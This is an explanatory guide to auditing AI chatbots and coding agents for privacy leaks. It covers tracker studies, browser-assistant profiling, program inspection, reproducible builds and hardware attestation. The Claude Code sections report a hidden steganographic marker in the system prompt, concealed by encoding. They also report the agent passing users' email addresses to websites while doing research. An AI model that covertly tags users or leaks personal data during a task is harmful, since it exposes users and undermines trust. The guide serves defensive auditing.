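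Switching between chats matters because the title doesn't exist until after the first prompt, so a test that sends one prompt and stops can miss it. Bekos and colleagues make this criticism of *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots by Jazlan and colleagues. Bekos's team also used a modified browser that logs what each script reads from the page, so they could tell which user action triggered a transmission. Of the 42 chatbots, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots leaked some conversation content, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address.

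Email addresses are often sent as hashes, but hashing doesn't make them anonymous. An advertising company that already knows an address can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one it received. Researchers can detect hashed addresses the same way, and *Tracking Conversations* searched for each identifier in more than a dozen encoded and hashed forms.

Phone apps need a different set-up. Researchers capture an app's traffic on a specially prepared phone and also use static analysis, examining the app's code without running it. Static analysis can find a tracking library that never became active during the test, but it can't show that the library sends anything. It also misses scripts that the app downloads later as part of a web page. This is a big gap for chatbots, because in a study by IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, 71% of the distinct addresses that the Android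 apps contacted came from web pages displayed inside the app. For Grok's app the share was 98%.

### Nine services in Madrid

The IMDEA study, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, dates from September 2026 and covers nine services in the browser and eight of them as Android apps. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, describes the design. The team ran all the tests in Spain in May 2026, using Chrome's developer tools and a Pixel 3a phone, with prompts modelled on a person worried about a medical condition. They varied three things:

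- whether the user ignored the cookie banner, rejected non-essential cookies or accepted them all
- whether the user was a guest, had a free account or paid
- whether the user shared the conversation

In the tests, the nine chatbots contacted 124 third-party domains belonging to 44 organisations, 34 of which the team classed as advertising and tracking services. All nine contacted at least one of these. Google's advertising and tag-management products appeared on seven of the nine websites, and its Firebase toolkit in all eight apps.

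Contacting a tracker is not the same as telling it about the conversation. Six websites and three apps did that too. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, lists the flows by service:

| Service | Conversation data sent from the browser | From the Android app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Links and identifiers to Datadog | Identifiers to Datadog |
| Claude | Links and identifiers to Datadog and Intercom | Identifiers to Datadog |
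| Gemini | Titles to Google Analytics | Not measured |
| Grok | Links and titles to several trackers; prompts and screenshots from shared chats | None seen |
| Perplexity | Links and identifiers to Datadog | A typed prompt to Wingify |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Links and titles to Intercom | None seen |
| DeepSeek, Copilot, Meta AI | None seen | None seen |

The recipients do different jobs. Datadog monitors software performance, Intercom provides support chat widgets, and Wingify runs tests that compare versions of a product. Vendors often hire such companies to work on their behalf. With cookies accepted, a single Grok conversation also reached seven trackers, including Meta, TikTok and X, and this sharing is harder to explain as part of running the service. A traffic capture shows who received the data, but not what they may do with it under their contracts.

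The headline counts also depend on what the researchers chose to count. Oliveira and colleagues treated Google Analytics as a third party even on Gemini, although Google owns both. Bekos and colleagues left out domains belonging to the chatbot's own vendor, so Gemini's titles would presumably not have counted as a leak in their study. The 34 advertising and tracking services in the IMDEA study include OneTrust, which supplies cookie banners, while Bekos and colleagues excluded such companies. These differences, along with the different countries and cookie choices, affect any comparison of "six of nine" with "21 of 42".

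The IMDEA team analysed each configuration once because pilot runs had behaved the same way every time. The clean results for DeepSeek, Copilot and Meta AI are therefore weaker evidence than the leaks. They also cover only conversation data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that Copilot's app sent the phone's advertising identifier to Adjust, a company that measures where app installations come from.

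### What refusing cookies or paying changes

Refusing cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active, according to Rijo. This figure doesn't measure what each service receives, so it can understate the effect of refusing. For Grok users on the web, refusing stopped all tracking of their own conversations, MacSouverain reports.

On Claude, refusing cookies stopped the Meta tracker, Datadog and a relay that forwards events to 11 advertising platforms. Intercom, which Anthropic classes as "necessary", received the conversation link and the user's email address whether or not the user refused. Perplexity sent the same two items to Datadog after a refusal. Le Chat, which Mistral has since renamed Vibe, offered no way to refuse and sent Intercom the conversation title as well as those two items. The Android apps had no cookie banners, and accepting the terms of use switched on all the trackers.

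Cornelißen notes that paying made no clear difference. The study left out business plans, so a company can't use it to judge whether its enterprise contract provides better treatment.

Sharing a conversation creates a new exposure on every service. All nine services made shared chats readable without a login, and trackers from nine outside companies ran on the share pages, which display the whole conversation. If a visitor opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, Meta and TikTok received the chat's title and last question, and TikTok also received an image of the conversation. The published example concerns a biopsy result. The visitor's cookie choice applies on that page, even if the person who shared the chat refused all cookies.

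### When the link opens the conversation

A conversation link normally contains a long random identifier that nobody could guess. The risk of sending it to a tracker depends on whether the vendor's server requires a login to open it. If it does, the tracker learns only that a certain user visited a certain chat at a certain time. If it doesn't, anyone with the link can read the conversation. The tracking company could download the full text from its own computers, even months later, and would also get any messages added in the meantime.

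By default, anyone with the link could open a Grok conversation, or a Perplexity conversation started without an account. On the other services, an unshared link opened only for its owner. ndurner makes this the main point of *LeakyLM*, a critique of the team's first findings. IMDEA published those findings in May, and they covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. ndurner argues that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified, because a leaked link could expose the conversation itself only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. That seems right about links, but the later study also found leaked conversation titles from Gemini and Le Chat, which reveal the topic whether or not the link opens.

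The researchers have no evidence that any tracking company has read a conversation. They planted test links in Grok chats, and Cornelißen reports 70 visits to them from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries, over hours to days. Some system followed the links, but it isn't clear which. Perplexity fetched planted links itself, even when the prompt told it not to, so Grok's own software may have made the visits to the Grok links. A follow-up could put a different link in each chat and open half of the chats only in a browser that blocks trackers. If only the links in the other half were visited, that would suggest the trackers were responsible.

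Open links would contradict two common promises in privacy notices. "Only you can see your chats unless you share them" is false if a logged-out stranger can open an unshared chat, even if no tracker learns the address. "We do not share your conversations with advertisers" is false, on any ordinary reading, if the page gives an advertising company a working link. A vendor might reply that it sent only an address and no content. That defence is weak for an open link, and it fails if the page also sends a prompt or a screenshot. The same traffic would not contradict a notice in which the vendor reserves the right to share submitted content with business partners.

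### How the companies responded

The researchers notified xAI on 17 April 2026. It had not replied by the time of the September manuscript, and Grok's links were still public on 10 September. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on 3 April, before the researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities on 13 April. The researchers suggest that a class action in the United States may have been the reason. OpenAI added a passage about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, and the researchers leave open whether their work prompted it. Spain's data protection authority asked in May for the matter to go before its European counterparts.

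### Assistants that read the pages you visit

A browser assistant is an extension that can summarise or answer questions about whatever page the user has open, so it can see far more than a chatbot's own website can, including a bank statement or a half-completed form. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria and colleagues audited ten of them, capturing their traffic and testing whether the assistants built a profile of the user.

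The researchers first used an assistant in ways that revealed personal traits, by searching, asking questions about web pages or requesting summaries. They then asked test questions, both in the same context and in a new one, to see whether the assistant had picked up those traits. In a control run, they asked the test questions without the earlier activity. This control is essential because a language model can guess a plausible age or income for anyone.

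Several assistants inferred traits such as age, gender, income and interests, and carried them over to other pages. The traffic showed assistants sending their vendors the full content of web pages and sometimes what users typed into forms. Some also sent prompts and identifiers to outside trackers such as Google Analytics, much as the chatbot websites did a year later.

Unlike the chatbot studies, the profiling test can show that information has been stored, because it checks whether an assistant can use in a new tab what the user revealed in an old one. But a negative result doesn't rule out profiling, since a vendor could keep a detailed profile and never let the assistant use it. The results are also from early 2025, and these products change quickly.

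### A small version with browser developer tools

Anyone with a desktop browser can repeat the core of these studies in an afternoon. They don't need an intercepting proxy, because the browser records its own requests before encrypting them.

1. Create a fresh browser profile without extensions, since an ad blocker would hide the traffic you are looking for. Register a throwaway account with an email address you use nowhere else.
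2. Before loading the chatbot, open the developer tools, choose the Network panel and tick "Preserve log", which keeps the record when the page changes.
3. Leave the cookie banner unanswered if the site allows it. Ask about something with an invented name, such as "quillfern allergy", so that the title will probably contain it. Send at least three messages, start a second chat, return to the first and reload the page. On Grok, one event that passed on the link and title fired only after three messages.
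4. Save the log as a HAR file, which is a text record of the requests. Search it for the invented word, the identifier in the chat's address, your email address and the hash of that address. On a Mac, `printf '%s' 'tester@example.org' | shasum -a 256` computes the commonest kind of hash. Remove login cookies before sharing the file.
5. Repeat everything in a new profile with cookies rejected, and again with cookies accepted.
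6. Paste the address of an unshared chat into a private window where you are logged out. If the conversation appears, the link is open. Then share a chat and record what its public page sends when a visitor opens it.

Most of the hits will be requests to the vendor's own servers. The interesting ones go elsewhere. A made-up example for Google Analytics would look like this:

```
https://www.google-analytics.com/g/collect?v=2
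  &dl=https%3A%2F%2Fchat.example%2Fc%2F8f31
  &dt=Quillfern%20Allergy%20Symptoms
```

The `dl` field holds the page's address and the `dt` field holds its title. If this request appears after the tester has rejected cookies, one line is enough to document the finding, as long as the tester also records the date, account type and country.

This method misses compressed or encoded data. It also misses requests from an extension's background process, which has its own developer tools window, and so misses much of what a browser assistant sends. Testing phone apps requires the more elaborate equipment described above.

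The largest gap is data that the vendor passes on from its own servers, as in Claude's relay. If the user accepts cookies, the browser sends events to an Anthropic domain, and Anthropic's servers forward them to the 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. A tester who looks only for unfamiliar domains would miss these requests, as would most ad blockers. The researchers identified the 11 platforms from a configuration file that the page downloads. In May, that file also listed the conversation title among the fields to withhold from Facebook. The file shows what Anthropic set up, but nobody outside the company can capture the forwarding itself. If Anthropic had kept the configuration on its servers, the browser would have held no trace of the platforms.

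## Inspecting the program, its files and its build

An installed program leaves far more to inspect than a web page's configuration file. The user's disk holds the code and settings that determine what the program sends, and often logs and saved conversations. These files can show what the program would do on another machine or what it keeps without sending, whereas a traffic capture records only what it did on one machine on one day.

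### Reading a program without its source code

Most vendors ship their programs in compiled form, as instructions for the processor. Compiling removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, but any text that the program needs while running usually stays in the file. That includes server addresses, error messages and the names of settings. The `strings` command prints it. A first look at a command-line agent could go like this, with "agent" standing for the program's name and "quillfern" for a canary:

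```
cp "$(which agent)" ./agent-copy
shasum -a 256 agent-copy
strings -n 8 agent-copy | grep -iE 'telemetry|analytics|https://'
touch start-of-test
# use the program for ten minutes
find ~ -newer start-of-test -type f
grep -rl "quillfern" ~/.agent
```

The `find` command lists every file that changed during the session, which often turns up folders the tester didn't know about. The last line searches one such folder for the canary. This search will miss a canary inside a compressed or encrypted file.

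Many AI products are relatively easy to read because their makers write them largely in JavaScript, which often ships as text even inside a larger program. Vendors usually minify the script, shrinking it by shortening names to a few letters. Minifying can't change server addresses or the names of environment variables, so those are good places to start reading.

A string in a program's file suggests what the program might do, but doesn't prove that it does it. *I reverse engineered Claude Code*, a post by vijaychauhanseo, lists more than 100 types of telemetry event and a remote kill switch in Anthropic's coding agent, but describes most of its findings as "gated or silent". Such code may never run on a given user's machine. The post also labels each claim as directly verified or inferred, which is a good practice to copy. The absence of a string is even weaker evidence, because a program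 can encode its text or download instructions later.

The files a program leaves on disk often reveal more than the program itself. According to *What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed*, Claude Code stores a permanent device identifier in `.claude.json` and keeps session transcripts indefinitely in `.claude/projects`, both in the user's home folder. A user can check whether old transcripts remain by sorting them by date. A vendor's promise to delete conversations from its servers doesn't cover these local copies.

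### Opening Microsoft Recall's database

Microsoft Recall shows how much a tester can learn by opening the files a program stores. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search it later. Microsoft stressed that the data stayed on the device and that Windows encrypted it.

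Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, ran a pre-release version of Windows Recall and looked in the folder where it kept its data. He found the screenshots there, along with an ordinary SQLite database that stored the extracted text in readable form. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, then published TotalRecall, a small program that copies and searches the data.

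Microsoft's statement about encryption was true but didn't help much. Windows encrypted the whole disk, which protects a switched-off laptop from a thief. But once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs, including malware. Microsoft hadn't said whom the encryption was meant to keep out, or when.

Microsoft pulled Recall from the June launch and described a new design in September 2024. Recall now stays off until the user turns it on. It encrypts its database with keys that depend on the computer's security chip. It decrypts the data only inside a protected area of memory, after the user passes a Windows Hello face, fingerprint or PIN check. This version reached general release in April 2025. Anyone who repeats Beaumont's test on it should find only encrypted data.

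In April 2026, Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, which waits until the user has unlocked Recall and then takes the data from a less protected Windows process that displays it, without attacking the encrypted database. Microsoft replied that this did not bypass a security boundary. That reply has some merit, because malware running under the user's account can often watch the screen anyway. But such malware captures only what appears after it arrives, while Recall's history can go back months. A report on a storage test should therefore state whether the app was locked or unlocked.

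### The marker in Claude Code's date line

Code inspection can also explain a signal that nobody would notice in a traffic capture, even though the capture contains all of it. On 30 June 2026, the developer Thereallo described a hidden function in version 2.1.196 of Claude Code (*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, 2026). With each request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that includes the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The function could change the apostrophe in "Today's" and the hyphens in the date.

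Thereallo published the code, so the conditions are clear:

1. Claude Code reads ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, a setting that sends its requests to some other server, such as a company's own gateway or a reseller. If the setting is empty or names api.anthropic.com, the date line stays normal.
2. Otherwise, it checks the computer's time zone. For Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it replaces the hyphens with slashes.
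3. It also compares the server's name with a list of domains and searches the name for 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", that point to Chinese AI companies. The result decides which of four similar-looking characters serves as the apostrophe.

Applied to some example set-ups, the rules give these results:

| Server in ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
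| None, or api.anthropic.com | Asia/Shanghai | Normal (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 |
| gateway.example.com | Europe/Paris | Normal (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 |
| gateway.example.com | Asia/Shanghai | Normal (U+0027) | 2026/06/30 |
| yunwu.ai (listed domain) | Europe/Paris | U+2019 | 2026-06-30 |
| deepseek.example.com (keyword) | Europe/Paris | U+02BC | 2026-06-30 |
| moonshot.ai (both) | Asia/Shanghai | U+02B9 | 2026/06/30 |

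Four possible apostrophe characters and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. That is far too little to identify a person, but it does sort users into groups, some of them broad. One entry on the domain list is "cn", and the code also matches any address that ends in a listed domain, so that entry covers every server under China's .cn domain.

News reports described these conditions imprecisely. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) ties the signal to the two Chinese time zones. But in the published code, a user in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic sent a normal date line, and a user in Paris with a gateway on a listed domain sent a marked one. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* says the check applied to users with "an active proxy", which readers could take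 to include the intercepting proxies used to capture traffic. Those proxies normally work through a different setting, HTTPS_PROXY, and leave ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL empty, so a tester who followed the usual capture procedure would have recorded only normal date lines.

### Why a capture contained the signal but not its meaning

If a company ran Claude Code through a gateway on a listed domain and kept a complete log of its requests, the marker would be in the log. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, a normal apostrophe is the single byte 27, while the one for a listed domain is the three bytes e2 80 99. Those three bytes encode the curly apostrophe found in most books, which many programs insert automatically. Nothing in the request links the character to a list of domains, so an engineer who spotted it would probably have blamed a text editor.

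Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* adds that a log viewer may convert the character or display it like any other apostrophe, so a screenshot is poor evidence. Testers should search the raw bytes.

A tester could have found the pattern without reading any code, by sending the same prompt from several time zones and server names and comparing the results byte by byte, but they would first have needed a reason to vary those two things. Comparing versions wouldn't have helped much. Zechner (2025) built a site that shows how Claude Code's prompts differ between any two versions, but if such a comparison runs against Anthropic's own server, the date line is normal in both.

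The code also hid the lists from a simple text search. It stored them with two layers of encoding. The first, XOR with the number 91, turns each character into another by flipping a fixed set of its bits. The second, base64, rewrites the result in letters, digits and a few symbols. The keyword list begins with "deepseek,", and under this scheme those nine characters become:

```
deepseek,   →   ?>>+(>>0w   →   Pz4+Kyg+PjB3
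```

The list was encoded, so searching the program for "deepseek" would have missed it. Anyone who had found the decoding function could have decoded the list in a minute, so the encoding hid it only from casual readers.

### Anthropic's explanation and what remains unknown

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the marker on X and called it "an experiment we launched in March". It was meant to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. According to Agentpedia, version 2.1.197 came out early on 1 July, though the removal isn't in that version's public list of changes. The Decoder quotes Shihipar's post directly, although Agentpedia calls the "March experiment" wording unconfirmed.

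The evidence for the marker itself is very strong. A second researcher, Adnane Khan, confirmed it in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Thereallo published the program's hash and checked that Anthropic had signed the program, which rules out a copy someone else had altered. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, traced the code back to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The release notes for that version didn't mention the code. The April date doesn't quite fit with a launch in March, and Anthropic has published no detailed account that would resolve the difference.

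The client's code shows how Claude Code wrote the marker. It is unknown who, if anyone, read it, whether they stored it, or whether any account was closed because of it, since only Anthropic's servers could show this. The marker could reach Anthropic only if the gateway forwarded the request with the punctuation intact.

Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks" in a memo, according to *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026). That phrase overstates the finding, since, as Penligent points out, nothing in the published code uploads files, steals credentials or lets anyone run commands on the user's machine. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature", but a weird choice for a tool that needs its users' trust.

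The marker was a weak way to catch resellers, though catching them is a legitimate aim and companies rarely publish their fraud checks. A serious reseller could avoid detection by renaming the server or changing the time zone. A company with an ordinary gateway had no reason to hide and no way of knowing about the check. Anthropic documents a switch for usage data, DISABLE_TELEMETRY, but none of the functions that Thereallo published check it, so a user who had set it would apparently have sent the marker anyway.

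Another line in the same listing, which attracted less attention, let Claude Code add a sentence next to the date giving the model the user's email address. In November, Lazzaroni's *Claude Code* (2026) reported complaints that the agent had been passing users' addresses to websites while doing research for them. Anthropic apologised and introduced a first protection, but tests published on 9 November raised doubts about whether it worked. The agent probably got the addresses from the line in the prompt, since a model can only pass on what it has received. Anyone auditing a prompt should list the personal details in it and check which of the agent's tools could send them elsewhere.

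### What the March 2026 source leak disclosed

Three months before the marker became public, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. Version 2.1.88, published on 31 March 2026, included a source map, a file that links minified code to the original so that programmers can trace errors. According to Kim's *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), this map contained the complete readable source. Other developers had copied the code widely by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging caused the leak and that it exposed no sensitive customer data (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

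The most quoted discovery was a list of text patterns for detecting frustrated users. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code checks prompts for swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently logs that the user was negative. Kim told the magazine that the signal doesn't change the model's answers and only measures whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, asked what else a company might later do with such a signal. Reading the client's source code can't reveal that, and Anthropic did not reply to the magazine.

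*What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed* reports that Claude Code attaches a user's email address, account identifier and organisation identifier to every analytics event if they log in with a Claude account, but not if they connect with an API key, the access code that developers pay with. Two testers running the same version with the same settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they logged in differently. The article also reports that two bugs keep the telemetry switches from working fully on Windows, and that switching telemetry off removes access to the longest conversations without warning. Testers can easily check both claims.

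Leaked source code can also mislead. The Claude Code leak contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background. *Inside Claude Code* notes that some of these switches compile to "false" in the published program, so users couldn't have turned them on. Source code also goes out of date quickly. If LegitMichel777's dating is right, the marker first shipped in version 2.1.91, two days after the leak, so even a complete review of the leaked version, 2.1.88, would have missed it.

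### Reproducible builds, step by step

Even up-to-date source is useful only if it is the source of the program that people run. A vendor could publish clean code and ship something else, on purpose or by mistake. A reproducible build closes this gap by letting anyone turn the published source into a bit-for-bit identical program. It takes five steps:

1. Fix the source. The vendor names the exact version of the code and of every outside library it uses. The code should come from the public repository, because a release archive can differ from it. In 2024, an attacker put a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool, and hid a crucial part of it only in the release archives.
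2. Fix the tools. The vendor publishes the exact compiler, settings and build instructions, ideally as a package that sets up the same environment on any machine.
3. Rebuild independently. Somebody outside the company follows the instructions on their own computer, preferably with a different clock, user name and folder.
4. Compare hashes. If the rebuilt program has the same hash as the vendor's download, the two are identical.
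5. Publish a signed record. The vendor and the rebuilders sign the hash of each release and put it where everyone can see it.

The last step guards against a vendor that gives one targeted customer a special build. If users check their downloads against the same public list, that customer will find that the special build isn't on it. A transparency log strengthens this check by making later changes to the list detectable.

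The comparison in step 4 is unforgiving. Take two "programs" that consist only of the word "hello", one of them with a line break at the end:

```
$ printf 'hello' | shasum -a 256
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
$ printf 'hello\n' | shasum -a 256
5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03
```

Two files can look the same on screen and differ by only one byte, yet have hashes that look unrelated. A tester therefore can't tell from mismatched hashes whether the difference is a harmless line break or a back door. To find out, the tester has to compare the contents of the files. A free tool called diffoscope unpacks both and lists the differences.

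Most mismatches are innocent. These are the usual causes:

- The build writes the current time into the program. Many build tools accept a fixed date instead, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.
- The program contains the name of the folder, user or computer that built it.
- The build packs files in whatever order the disk returns them, or sorts them differently under another language setting.
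- The rebuilder has a slightly different compiler or library.
- The vendor's download includes a digital signature, which nobody else can produce. Rebuilders have to remove it or compare everything except the signature.

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running a Bitcoin node, does all this for its releases. Volunteers build each version separately with Guix, a system that fixes the compiler and other tools, and post signed lists of hashes in a public repository called guix.sigs. With a copy of that repository and a downloaded release, a user can compare them:

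```
shasum -a 256 bitcoin-29.0-x86_64-linux-gnu.tar.gz
grep x86_64-linux-gnu.tar.gz guix.sigs/29.0/*/all.SHA256SUMS
```

The first command prints the hash of the user's file, and the second prints the hash that each volunteer obtained. These hashes should all match. Careful users also check the volunteers' signatures, and those who are still sceptical can run the build themselves and compare the result. The messaging app Signal offers a similar check for its Android version, with a script that compares the files but ignores the app's signature.

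A user can do only a small part of this checking for Claude Code 2.1.196. They can compare their copy's hash with the one Thereallo published, which starts with 6fc6e61a. If the full hashes match, the findings apply to their copy. But they can't rebuild the program, because Anthropic hasn't published matching source and build instructions.

A successful rebuild proves that the program came from the source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. If Anthropic had published the marker's code and a reproducible build, every hash would have matched even though the program contained the marker.

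### Does Grok Build's published source settle the matter?

On 15 July 2026, xAI released the source code of Grok Build, three days after the write-up about the program's repository uploads. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code and had Claude Code help find the interesting parts. The release still contained remnants of the upload code, but the function for uploading a session's state now only returned a fixed error.

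That fixed error stays in place until somebody installs a different version, unlike the server setting that had stopped the uploads two days earlier. But it affects only that one function. A full review would list every place where the program fetches settings from xAI's servers and work out what each setting can switch on.

The published code almost certainly isn't the code of version 0.2.93, which cereblab had caught uploading whole repositories. Nobody can reconstruct that version from the release either, because xAI published the code as a single commit, with no record of earlier changes. A reader of the July source therefore can't check the company's assurance that it had always respected users' choice to disable uploads, since that assurance concerns earlier versions.

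Reading the source doesn't show whether it matches the versions that xAI shipped afterwards. Checking that would take source labelled for each release, fixed build tools and an independent rebuild with the same hash. Elon Musk has promised something close to this for X, the social network. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes a post in which Musk says that the company will publish all of X's code. Outside reviewers could then examine the running system "to confirm that the open source code is what is running". The quoted promise doesn't mention Grok Build.

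Users of Grok Build, unlike users of X, can compile the program themselves. If they do, they know which source their copy came from, regardless of what xAI ships to everyone else. xAI also says that people can run Grok Build with their own model, which would remove the need to send code to xAI's servers.

An automatic update can replace a program after a user has reviewed its code, built it and confirmed its hash, and those checks don't cover the new version. Malwarebytes advises developers in sensitive environments to record the hashes of their AI clients and to review updates at least briefly before installing them. Delaying an update may also delay an urgent security fix, so a reasonable compromise is to test each new version on a spare machine for a day or two, with the proxy running and the canaries in place, before using it for real work.

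## Checking a remote server through hardware attestation

A user can hash a program on their own disk, but not one that runs in a vendor's data centre. They can't rely on the vendor to supply the hash, because a dishonest vendor could send the hash of a clean program while running a different one. With remote attestation, the server's processor computes the hash and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip.

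The processor does this for software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. On current servers, this is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator with full control of the host computer sees only scrambled data. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, Intel calls its version TDX, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode for the chip that runs the model. With these parts, a company can in principle answer a prompt without being able to read it. (In a related use, Google DeepMind (2026) keeps outside testers' questions in a cryptographic "box" so that they can't leak into later training.)

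Attestation matters most for promises about storage, which a traffic capture can't test. If outsiders can read the server's code, confirm that it never saves prompts, and confirm that the server runs that code, they have real evidence about retention.

### From the chip to the prompt

The chain has six links:

1. The protected machine starts. The processor sets aside encrypted memory and loads the software into it.
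2. The processor measures the software. It hashes what it has loaded, and the result, called a measurement, identifies that exact software. Files that arrive later are covered only if the measured software checks them.
3. The processor signs a report. The report contains the measurement, some security settings and a random number that the client has just sent, which shows that the report is new. The chip maker has certified the signing key, and the client follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, of which it carries a copy.
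4. The client compares the measurement with that of a published release. If the release has a reproducible build, anyone can work out the right measurement from the source code. If not, users have to trust whoever compiled it.
5. The client looks for the measurement in a transparency log. A vendor that runs a special version for one customer then has to leave a public record of it.
6. The client checks the encryption key. The protected machine creates a key pair, keeps the secret half in its own memory and puts a hash of the public half in the signed report. The client encrypts the prompt with that public key.

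The sixth link ties the encryption key to the attestation report, and the other five prove little without it. An operator could otherwise pass the user a genuine report from a machine running the expected software, but supply its own encryption key and read the prompt. Including the key's hash in the report prevents this, because only the measured software can then decrypt the prompt.

Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) describes a working version. Tinfoil publishes its source code on GitHub. GitHub's servers automatically compile the code and record the measurement, the repository and the exact version of the code in a public log run by Sigstore, a service for signing software. A verifier in the user's browser or app fetches the log entry, checks the chip's report and compares the measurement in the report with the one in the log. As of the post's last update, in September 2025, Tinfoil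 was still working on reproducible builds, so its users relied on GitHub to compile the code honestly.

Many designs have several servers, and the client checks only the first. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes one in which the model server starts only after a checking program has confirmed the GPU's own attestation. That program is part of the measured software, so users don't need to examine the GPU's evidence themselves. This is sound as long as the measured code stops when a check fails.

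The check adds too little delay to justify skipping any part of it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) found that the check, which runs once per session, took less than 5 milliseconds on Amazon's TEE in 95% of cases. The model typically took about 1.3 seconds to begin its answer.

### How a client refuses

Meta (2025) set a good standard for Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features: any attempt to weaken the protection must make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". For the client, failing closed means that no prompt leaves the device until every check has passed. In simplified form:

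```
nonce  = 32 random bytes
report = ask_server_for_report(nonce)

if signature does not lead to the chip maker's root:  stop
if report.nonce is not nonce:                         stop
if report allows debugging:                           stop
if firmware is older than the minimum:                stop
if measurement is not an approved release:            stop
if measurement has no valid log proof:                stop
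if report.key_hash is not sha256(server_key):         stop

send(encrypt(prompt, server_key))
```

The prompt appears only in the last line. If someone has altered the server, the measurement differs and the client stops before reaching that line. WhatsApp's client works this way, according to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The app carries AMD's root key and a key belonging to Cloudflare, which runs Meta's log. If any part of the check fails, the app closes the connection without sending the user's data.

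Checks deeper inside the system can fail less safely. Meta's server also verified its model files against the log at startup. When the auditors altered one of those files, the verifying program printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway, and users had no way to notice. Meta then made the main service depend on the verifying program, and the auditors confirmed that the service no longer starts if verification fails.

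A tester can also check this from the outside by putting the client behind an intercepting proxy, which has to replace the server's key with its own. That key isn't in the signed report, so the client should refuse the connection. Some clients encrypt the prompt separately inside an ordinary connection, in which case the proxy will record a request but the canary in it should be unreadable. A refusal doesn't prove that the client checks attestation, because certificate pinning causes refusals too. If the client is open source, the tester can check more directly by changing one character of the measurement that the client accepts, rebuilding the client and trying to send a canary. The client should refuse. It should work again once the character is restored, and this second run is needed because a broken client would also fail to send the canary.

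### Proving that a log contains an entry

A phone can't download a whole log every time someone asks a question. For a million entries, the hashes alone would come to 32 MB. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. The operator then signs the root.

Take a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8. H stands for hashing two values together:

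```
h12   = H(h1, h2)        h34   = H(h3, h4)
h56   = H(h5, h6)        h78   = H(h7, h8)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)      h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server sends only h4, h12 and h5678. The client computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and then combines the result with h5678. If the final hash equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. A cheating server would need a different entry that leads to the same root, and nobody knows how to find one when the log uses a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

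Eight entries needed three hashes because 2³ = 8. Each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries need about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A log with a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. A dishonest operator could keep two, showing a clean one to researchers and another to a targeted user. Clients and researchers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they receive. A second kind of proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, so the operator has not changed or removed earlier entries.

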